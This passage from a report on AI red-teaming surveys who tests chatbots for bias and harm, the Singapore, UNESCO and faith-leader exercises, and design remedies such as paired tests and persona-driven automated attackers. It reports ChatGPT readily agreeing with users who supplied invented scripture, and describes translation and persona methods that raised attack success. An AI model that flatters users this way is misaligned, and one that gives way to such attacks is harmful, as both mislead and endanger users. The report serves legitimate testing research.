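Research on how red-teaming affects testers is recent. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024), a workshop proposal, listed testers' well-being as a subject for study, including how organisations could reduce the harm from exposure to disturbing material.

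### Public exercises

At the 2023 DEF CON event, volunteers tested chatbots from several developers on set challenges. The organisers invited some community-college students, but most testers were conference visitors, and nobody recruited them for being affected by a particular harm. Few of their conversations were about race or gender, as the comparison with STAR showed.

It is hard to tell whether the recruited testers found harms that the developers had missed. A count of successful attacks doesn't show how many were new unless the developers also publish the faults they already knew about. Fixes are also hard to confirm from outside, because a chatbot that refuses one version of a question after an update may still answer another.

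Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gave testers more say over what to look for. It worked with Humane Intelligence, an American nonprofit that had also helped organise the DEF CON event. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 specialists from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, tested four models in November 2024, using English and a language of their own country. Another 308 people took part online in December.

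Before the event, the specialists gave examples of bias in their countries and voted on which kinds mattered most. The organisers had started with the categories in BBQ, the American bias benchmark. Indian participants added caste, and the Vietnamese added prejudice against the young, because older people are more respected in Vietnam. Specialists from five of the nine countries put geography among their top three concerns, but BBQ has no category for regional bias within a country. In the invented example, the eight testers from the capital also left out regional bias when they tested the hiring assistant.

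IMDA reports that in every country, the models described people from capital cities and richer regions more favourably. But some questions forced the model to choose between two groups, and IMDA acknowledges that the answers may not reveal a bias. In early checks, the models seemed to pick whichever group came first.

In one English test, a model wrote a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners. It gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. The tester flagged these as racial stereotypes. A reader who didn't know what the names implied would see nothing wrong. But one conversation is weak evidence of bias, because a model that assigned the three names at random would match all three stereotypes one time in six.

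The specialists flagged 2,209 answers as biased at the in-person event, and annotators accepted 1,335 of them. The table shows the share they accepted.

| Type of bias | Flagged answers accepted, English | Flagged answers accepted, regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 47% | 70% |
| Geography or national identity | 49% | 65% |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 56% | 64% |
| Socio-economic | 46% | 66% |
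| Specific to one country | 44% | 77% |
| All | 49% | 67% |

IMDA calls these figures success rates and suggests that the models' safeguards are weaker in the regional languages. That is plausible, but the figures measure how often annotators agreed with testers, not how often the models were biased. At the in-person event, staff affiliated with IMDA scored the English answers, while each country had its own annotator for answers in its language. Differences between annotators could therefore explain part of the gap between English and the regional languages.

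The gap was widest for biases specific to one country, as privilege hazard would predict if the English annotators were less familiar with them. But the answers also differed between the two languages, so this is only weak evidence. Researchers could check by asking both sets of annotators to score the same answers in translation.

IMDA also reports that 86 percent of the accepted examples needed only one prompt. Its scoring encouraged this, because testers earned three points for succeeding with one prompt and one point for succeeding with three. The result shows that bias was easy to find, but the exercise would have missed harms that emerge slowly.

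The specialists probably found some biases that the developers had not tested for, but the report doesn't compare the findings with the developers' own records. The next steps it lists are to build benchmarks from the data and automate more of the testing, with no mention of fixes that developers had already made. The next challenge, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), brought together more than 80 people from 14 countries to test for data leaks, so it did not show whether the biases from 2024 remained.

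Humane Intelligence also worked with UNESCO, the United Nations' education, science and culture agency, on an exercise about gender-based violence. *Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Chowdhury, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) is a guide, based on that exercise, for organisations that want to run their own tests. It counts lived experience as expertise and suggests that the people a technology affects most are often best placed to identify its harms.

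The testers in UNESCO's own exercise were senior diplomats and UNESCO staff. Some may well have experienced online abuse, since the guide reports that 58 percent of young women and girls worldwide have been harassed online, but the organisers don't say they chose them for that reason. They also kept the model's name secret, so readers can't check whether its developer already knew about the problems or later fixed them.

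### Faith leaders at Microsoft

*Red teaming with faith leaders* (Lutz and Weyl, 2026) describes a smaller exercise with a clearer comparison. Eleven Jewish, Muslim and Christian leaders from the Seattle area spent a day at Microsoft Research testing ChatGPT with GPT-5. They wrote 738 prompts covering 126 scenarios, many based on problems their congregants had brought to them.

The organisers had suggested dividing users into benign and malicious. The faith leaders found this too simple, because a sincere believer can also ask for something dangerous. They worried, for example, that an abusive husband might use an AI-generated religious ruling to control his wife, or that someone in a mental health crisis might ask for confirmation that they were a prophet. One leader's congregation had suffered a shooting, so the group also considered how an attacker might use a chatbot.

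The religious leaders who tested ChatGPT thought its answers were better than expected overall, but they found inconsistencies that a single tester would have missed. For example, it offered to pray for a priest but refused to pray for a rabbi on the same team. The leaders also complained that it agreed too readily with users, even those who supplied invented scripture.

Lutz and Weyl then gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 671 prompts based on the workshop and ran its answers through a Microsoft filter that scores hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. The filter gave 87 percent of the answers a score of zero. It did not flag the exchange about a user who wanted to run up credit card debt before the end of the world, or one about a user who heard Jesus speaking and rejected the idea that this was mental illness. Neither problem fits the filter's four categories well.

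The filter could also be too strict. It flagged an answer about a Shia mourning ritual for violence and self-harm, although a participant thought the answer was fairly balanced. So in some disagreements with the faith leaders, the filter had raised a false alarm rather than missed a harm.

This is the best evidence from these exercises that outside testers can find harms that a standard tool misses. It doesn't show that OpenAI's own testers missed them, because the filter belongs to Microsoft and the researchers had no record of OpenAI's internal tests. Lutz and Weyl report no resulting changes to ChatGPT.

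They also wrote four new automated scorers based on the leaders' concerns. By these measures, only 47 percent of GPT-4o's answers acknowledged the user's faith and 23 percent directed the user to human help. Whether leaving these out is harmful depends partly on the user. A gay teenager whose congregation has rejected them may not want a chatbot to recommend talking to clergy. Faith leaders know a great deal about spiritual crises, but they also have an interest in people bringing such problems to them.

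### Can affected people change what others say?

An affected person's presence may also change how the rest of a team behaves. The best-known evidence comes from jury research. For *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (2006), the psychologist Samuel Sommers asked mock juries to consider the trial of a Black defendant. Some juries had six White members, and others had four White and two Black members.

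The mixed juries discussed a wider range of information, and Black jurors weren't the only reason. White jurors in mixed groups mentioned more facts from the case, made fewer factual errors and were more willing to discuss racism than White jurors in all-White groups. The White jurors in mixed groups were also more lenient towards the defendant before the discussion began, so the Black jurors' comments can't have caused this leniency.

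If the same happened in red-teaming, hiring two testers from the coast might make the six from the capital more careful, a benefit that the simple detection model leaves out.

White jurors may have been more lenient because they wanted to appear unprejudiced, which would be a change in their threshold for convicting. But they also made fewer factual errors, which suggests that they paid closer attention. Crowd workers who test a chatbot alone at home would not get this benefit, however varied the crowd, because they don't sit in one room and have to agree on a verdict as jurors do.

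Sommers also asked half of the juries questions about racism before the trial, and this too made jurors more lenient. A well-chosen question might therefore produce some of the effect of a mixed group. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a red team. That experiment would need planted faults to show whether majority-group members found more harms or only talked about them more.

### Objections to participation

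Affected people can be recruited too late to influence what gets built. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a report by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on interviews with 26 people and observations of three public events. It argues that the public gets to evaluate only systems that companies have already built. If the company with the hiring assistant invites applicants from the coast to test it, they can report that their scores are too low, but they have no say in whether a machine should learn from the company's past hiring decisions at all.

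Singh and colleagues still see value in public events because they think these teach people how AI systems fail, and participants in the KAIST study described this kind of learning. But a company that wants to educate the public should say so rather than present the event as proof that its product is safe. Singapore's specialists had somewhat more influence because they helped choose the categories, although they too tested finished models.

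Another objection is that companies get valuable work from affected people for little or nothing and leave them with the distress. Lutz and Weyl fed the faith leaders but did not pay them, explaining that many clergy can't accept payment and that unpaid participation is normal at interfaith events. This is reasonable for one day of academic research, but a company that used the results to improve a product would have a weaker excuse. It could offer a donation to each congregation.

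Prolonged red-teaming may also do more damage than a single session. The KAIST researchers cite studies of content moderators who reviewed child sexual abuse material and developed trauma symptoms at levels comparable to those of emergency workers. Red teamers usually see less extreme material, but they have to provoke it as well as read it. Paying them for each successful attack would give them a reason to continue when they ought to stop.

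Leaving all the testing to outsiders might be kinder to affected people, but it would also let outsiders decide what counts as harm. In the STAR trial, belonging to the target group seemed to matter more for judging conversations than for provoking failures. Affected people could therefore choose what to test and judge a limited sample of the answers, while other testers try to provoke most of the failures. This should reduce affected people's exposure to harmful content, though nobody has measured whether it would reduce their distress.

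Recruiting affected people can also leave one person speaking for a whole group. The researchers in the KAIST study chose all 20 participants for their bad experiences, yet two said the stereotype caused them no discomfort and two said it made them very uncomfortable. A company that recruited only one of these four would get a misleading impression of the others.

Táíwò's argument about who gets into the room also applies here. Japan's six representatives in Singapore came from universities, research bodies, the national AI Safety Institute and a deep-learning association, according to the University of Tokyo (2024). They were well qualified to discuss Japanese culture but less likely to know from experience how a chatbot treats someone who left school early, although Japan's participants had named socio-economic bias as one of their three main concerns.

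The most serious objection is that testers may find a real problem but have no power to get it fixed. Lutz and Weyl use the term "participatory ceiling", from work by Harini Suresh and colleagues, for the point where communities can report a problem but only the developer can decide what to do about it. Companies sometimes overrule their own red teams, and unpaid outside testers have even less influence.

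Lutz and Weyl reply that communities can test a released system without an invitation. Their automated audit cost less than $30, so a congregation could afford to repeat it with each new model and publish the results. This would at least show whether the answers had improved, but it wouldn't oblige OpenAI to change anything. It also works only if the public knows which model the testers used, and UNESCO's exercise kept that secret.

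## Can better test design replace a more varied team?

Better test design can make up for much of what a homogeneous team doesn't know, but mostly after someone has named the group or the harm. A company can spread its tests over a list of groups, compare matched inputs, and stop averages from hiding a minority's objections. These methods don't show what belongs on the list, so the company still needs people who know the harm, though it may not need to hire them as testers.

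### Spreading tests over a grid

Testers who choose their own targets may all choose the same ones. A coverage grid prevents this by assigning a fixed number of tests to every combination of group, harm and use. Suppose the company with the invented hiring assistant lists 12 groups, 5 harms (such as a lower score or a demeaning summary) and 4 uses (such as ranking applicants or drafting rejection letters). The grid then has 12 × 5 × 4 = 240 cells, and 20 sessions per cell makes 4,800 sessions. If each session takes 12 minutes, the average in the STAR trial, the testing takes 960 hours, or three full weeks for eight testers.

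Twenty sessions will usually reveal a common failure but not a rare one. If the assistant fails in 10 percent of the sessions in a cell, the team has an 88 percent chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.9²⁰). If it fails in 1 percent, the chance is 18 percent.

If region isn't one of the 12 groups, it gets none of the 4,800 sessions. Doubling the sessions in every cell would require another 4,800 and still leave region untested, while adding region as a thirteenth group would take only 400. A grid stops a team from neglecting groups it has already listed. It also lets outsiders inspect the list, so an applicant from the coast can see what is missing.

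The wording of each cell matters too. In simulations by Feffer and colleagues, AI attackers succeeded more often with instructions that named a harm broadly or very specifically than with moderately specific ones. "Regional bias" might therefore be a worse instruction than "lower scores for people from coastal schools". But the simulations covered physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy, not discrimination.

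### Where the lists come from

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, ten of whom reused existing red-teaming datasets and often adopted their harm categories too. One practitioner considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published taxonomy of risks. Another mostly sampled requests for illegal advice, judging fake news about celebrities to be less severe.

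People who built a dataset from scratch made these choices themselves. One team that wanted to test for stigmas gathered examples by asking people and reading papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. A filter like this could remove a harm that someone from the affected group had mentioned, because the team had never come across it.

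Another practitioner collected conversations in which real users had tried to break a chatbot, then sorted them into six kinds of risk. This method can reveal a harm that nobody listed in advance, as long as a user provoked it and the researcher recognised it.

People also brought assumptions to judging the outputs. Eight of the 22 practitioners used some human evaluation, but most reported no particular criterion for choosing annotators. One said their annotators were well educated, with graduate degrees. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming. We can't tell from the interviews which harms the datasets missed as a result, because nobody compared the datasets with an independent list of harms.

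Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that an automated attacker can search a list of harms more thoroughly than people can but cannot detect that an entry is missing. As a test, Gaikwad put 75 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers in the other languages (9.3 percent) were unsafe. Software judged the answers, and no native speaker checked them.

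If the software was right, a list in English misses failures. But the test took about two hours on a laptop and didn't require anyone who spoke the other languages, so a homogeneous team could have run it once someone thought of it.

Gaikwad also compares AI testing with pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people, and a 2020 study found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in White ones. But researchers had already documented the effect in 2005, so a more complete list of tests would not have been enough unless somebody also acted on the results.

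### Paired tests and results by group

A paired test compares a system's answers to two inputs that differ only in a marker of group membership, such as a name. It helps testers both provoke and judge a failure, because they don't have to recognise a slight in either answer. If the hiring assistant gives one application 71 points and the other 66, anyone can see the difference.

A single pair proves little, because a language model may score the same application differently on different runs. The smallest average gap that a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting is roughly:

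smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of pairs)

If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 10 points, a test with 20 pairs can reliably detect only gaps of about 6 points or more, while one with 200 pairs can detect gaps of about 2. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recommends that auditors report the smallest gap their test can reliably detect, report the model's ordinary variability, and use several names for each group. Its own audit found no disparity, but that result applies only to the task tested, since the same families of model have shown bias in other tasks, including recruitment.

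Paired tests also don't require testers to guess which way a bias runs. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran 24,024 paired comparisons on each of 14 models, using résumés with White-coded or Black-coded names. The bias reversed direction between model generations, and only one model favoured the White-coded names. A team that knew the older findings and looked only for bias against Black applicants could have missed the opposite bias in newer models.

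Someone still has to choose the marker. A paired test that added "I come from the coast" would miss the bias and wrongly reassure the company, while one that swapped the school names would reveal it. Testers who didn't grow up on the coast could make that swap using a public list of schools by district.

Advice is harder to compare than scores. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) uses software to measure differences in language between paired answers. These measurements can show that a chatbot addresses two groups differently, but a person still has to decide whether the difference demeans anyone.

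An overall average can hide a failure on one group, as it did with the face-analysis programs, so a company should also report results for each group. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with nearly 44,000 attacks targeting 16 minority groups. Within a single model, the share of attacks it resisted varied by up to 42 percent depending on the group targeted. The attacks began from different hateful texts for each group, which may explain part of this gap.

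Reporting by group helps mainly at the last step, when managers decide what to fix, because they can't use a good average to justify ignoring one group's failures. Each group in the grid above gets 400 sessions, which is usually enough to tell a 5 percent failure rate from a 10 percent one, but the 20 sessions in a single cell are too few.

### Giving a minority more seats

A company can also change how it combines annotators' ratings, so that the majority doesn't outvote the people who recognise a harm. STAR's arbitrators did this by reading the explanations on both sides. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, use a statistical method:

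1. Annotators from different groups rate many examples.
2. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new example.
3. The company decides how many seats on a jury go to each group.
4. The system draws many juries of this kind and predicts every juror's rating.
5. It averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of these averages.

Suppose the hiring assistant writes that an applicant "may need coaching before client-facing work". On a harm scale from 0 to 4, annotators from the capital rate the comment 0.5 and those from the coast rate it 3. The average rating is 0.71 for a jury of 12 with one coastal member and 1.75 for a jury of 12 with six coastal members. If the company reviews every comment with an average above 1.5, it reviews this one only with the second jury.

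The method requires a company to state how much weight it gives each group. But it can't include a group whose members never rated anything, and its jurors are a model's predictions of how annotators would respond. If coastal annotators have only rated insults, the model may not predict that they would object to a polite rejection.

### Automated testers with invented identities

Automated red-teaming often begins with a set of harmful requests, which a language model rewrites to try to get a harmful answer from the model being tested. RainbowPlus varies the risk category and attack style. *PersonaTeaming* adds a persona for the rewriting model to adopt. The researchers used up to 150 requests from a public benchmark to attack six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

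| Persona | Average attack success | Diversity of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (RainbowPlus) | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Experts invented by the model | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Ordinary users invented by the model | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The diversity score is 1 minus a measure of how much the prompts' wording overlaps. Ten differently worded prompts about one harm can therefore score higher than ten similarly worded prompts about different harms. The expert personas mainly raised the success rate, while most of the ordinary-user personas made the wording more varied. An earlier 2025 version of *PersonaTeaming* reported gains in the success rate of up to 144.1 percent, but the best average gain across the six models was 68 percent.

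These results suggest that personas help provoke failures. They don't show that personas find harms missing from the original list, since every attack started from an existing request.

A study with 11 practitioners is more encouraging on that point. The participants wrote their own personas, and every participant was surprised by some of the prompts the system generated from them. For example, one participant described a product designer, and the system wrote a prompt asking for a speech that undermined the needs of disabled people so that the designer could spend less time on accessibility. But participants always used the persona tool last and for the longest time, and the researchers did not count how many new kinds of harm each method uncovered.

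*PersonaTeaming* acknowledges that its personas can be "fairly stereotypical". Automated testers can instead get local knowledge from real cases. *Anecdoctoring* (2025) generates disinformation tests from fact checks, which reflect the language and culture in which a false story spread. A company could similarly generate tests for its hiring assistant from past complaints of discrimination.

### Simulated people differ from real ones

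*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared answers from 3,200 people in the United States with those of four language models told to adopt one of 16 identities. When asked what life is like for people with impaired vision, models posing as members of that group sounded more like outsiders imitating them than like actual members in 18 of 24 comparisons. When asked about immigration in this role, GPT-4 focused on being unable to see the faces of people at the border.

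Wang and colleagues suggest that outsiders write much of the text that names a group, and that training rewards models for the most likely answer, which flattens differences within the group. Using a name typical of the group instead of its label, or adding randomness, reduced these problems but did not remove them. Wang and colleagues did not find the imitation problem when models judged qualities such as toxicity, where identity made little difference to the answers.

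Those models date from 2023, but newer ones also distort identity. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, against two large surveys. Political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to about 67 percent among simulated ones. The larger models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest.

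Some research reports the opposite problem, that simulated people are too alike. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) describes a study in which simulated people varied less than real people on 154 of 164 measures. Both problems can occur together. Suppose the difference between two groups' averages contributes 1 unit of variance, and differences within the groups contribute 9. Group membership then explains 10 percent of the variation. If a model gets both averages right but shrinks the variance within groups to 1, membership explains 50 percent.

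Models may also make different groups too similar, as *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found, so a company can't correct for the bias by assuming it always runs in one direction. A red team that lets a model invent the personas may also end up testing with stereotypes. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), several models produced too many LGBTQ+ and non-binary characters when researchers set a trait called Psychoticism to its maximum.

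### Models as judges

Large exercises produce more output than people can read. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues about a competition with more than 2 million chats. Developers therefore often use a language model to judge which answers are harmful, which raises the question of whose judgement the model reproduces.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models with human annotators. Without demographic instructions, the models' ratings were generally closest to those of White and college-educated people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found that models' judgements of what is legally reasonable were closest to those of older, White, male and more educated respondents. A model judge's ratings may therefore resemble those of the homogeneous team they are supposed to correct.

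Telling a model to judge as a member of a group can move its ratings further from that group's real ratings. Black annotators rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments 0.052 above the overall average on a scale from 0 to 1. When Occhipinti and colleagues told models trained to follow instructions to answer as Black annotators, the models' ratings rose by 0.080 and ended up further from Black annotators' real ratings. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above the average, but telling the models to answer as women raised their ratings by 0.039. Maurer and colleagues reanalysed these same annotators' ratings, so a few unusually strict people may have shaped the group averages.

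Models do better when they estimate a group's opinion than when they pretend to belong to the group. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of a group would find each of 120 comments toxic, and checked the answers against ratings from at least 50 members of the group. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings.

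That is a fairly easy standard to meet. If 30 percent of women find a comment toxic, the average of four women's yes-or-no answers will typically be off by about 23 percentage points. That level of accuracy may still be better than a panel with no women would achieve.

The estimates were less accurate for narrower groups and generally for rarer ones. Most models were also worse than people at predicting where non-binary people and men would disagree. A company should therefore trust a model's estimates least for groups like the hiring assistant's coastal applicants, whom the company's own annotators may also misunderstand.

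### Finding harms after release

Complaint channels and user-led audits don't depend on what the red team can imagine, because people report what has happened to them. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) credits users' lived experience and knowledge of their own situation. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) notes that experts often miss serious problems that users notice soon after release, partly because some appear only in particular settings. But *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) says there was little research on how such audits work in practice.

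These methods work best when users can compare results, as they can with a search engine. A rejected applicant sees neither their own score nor anyone else's, and may never learn that software was involved.

People who complain about AI harms may also resemble the testers. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) built a list of AI harms from comments on Reddit, whose users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. It warns that the list probably under-represents harms to older people, women, marginalised communities and people who don't speak English. Gaikwad makes a similar point about databases of AI incidents, which rely mostly on English-language news.

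Companies can encourage more reports by paying outsiders who find biases, just as software companies pay people who find security flaws. Two articles proposed these "bias bounties" in 2018, according to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), and Twitter offered them for its image-cropping algorithm in July 2021. Even with payment, entrants need time and technical confidence. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) adds that bounties don't relieve developers of the duty to test before release. An applicant can report the hiring assistant only once it is in use, when other people have already missed out on jobs.

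### What the remedies leave to people

| Remedy | Step it improves | Evidence | Main cost | Remaining blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage grid | Choosing what to test | Instructions strongly affect what testers explore | Many sessions | Anything not on the list |
| Paired tests | Provoking and judging | Good for scores, weaker for advice | Low once automated | Markers that nobody varies |
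| Results by group | Reporting and fixing | Averages can hide large gaps, but effect on fixes unknown | Larger samples | Unlisted or very small groups |
| Jury learning | Judging | Depends on how well a model predicts annotators | Ratings from every group | New harms and groups without ratings |
| AI personas | Provoking | More successful attacks, mainly with expert personas | Computing time | Harms absent from the starting requests |
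| Model judges | Judging | Mixed, and worse for specific groups | Computing time | Views that the model misrepresents |
| Complaints and user audits | Choosing what to test | Case studies | Harm comes first | Harms that users can't see or report |
| Bias bounties | Choosing and provoking | Little on what they find | Prizes and staff time | Harms that entrants don't know about |

Most of these remedies let eight testers from the capital do useful work on regional bias once they know to look for it. Getting that knowledge may take little time. If each person from the coast has an independent 30 percent chance of mentioning a particular harm in an hour's interview, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of ten people will mention it (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The ten interviews would take about 1 percent of the time needed for the original grid.

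The company would still have to think of interviewing people from the coast. It could reduce this problem by asking a broad sample of applicants, without naming any group, how employers have treated them unfairly. It should also let some of those applicants help decide which answers go on the list, so that the testers don't remove answers that seem unlikely to them.
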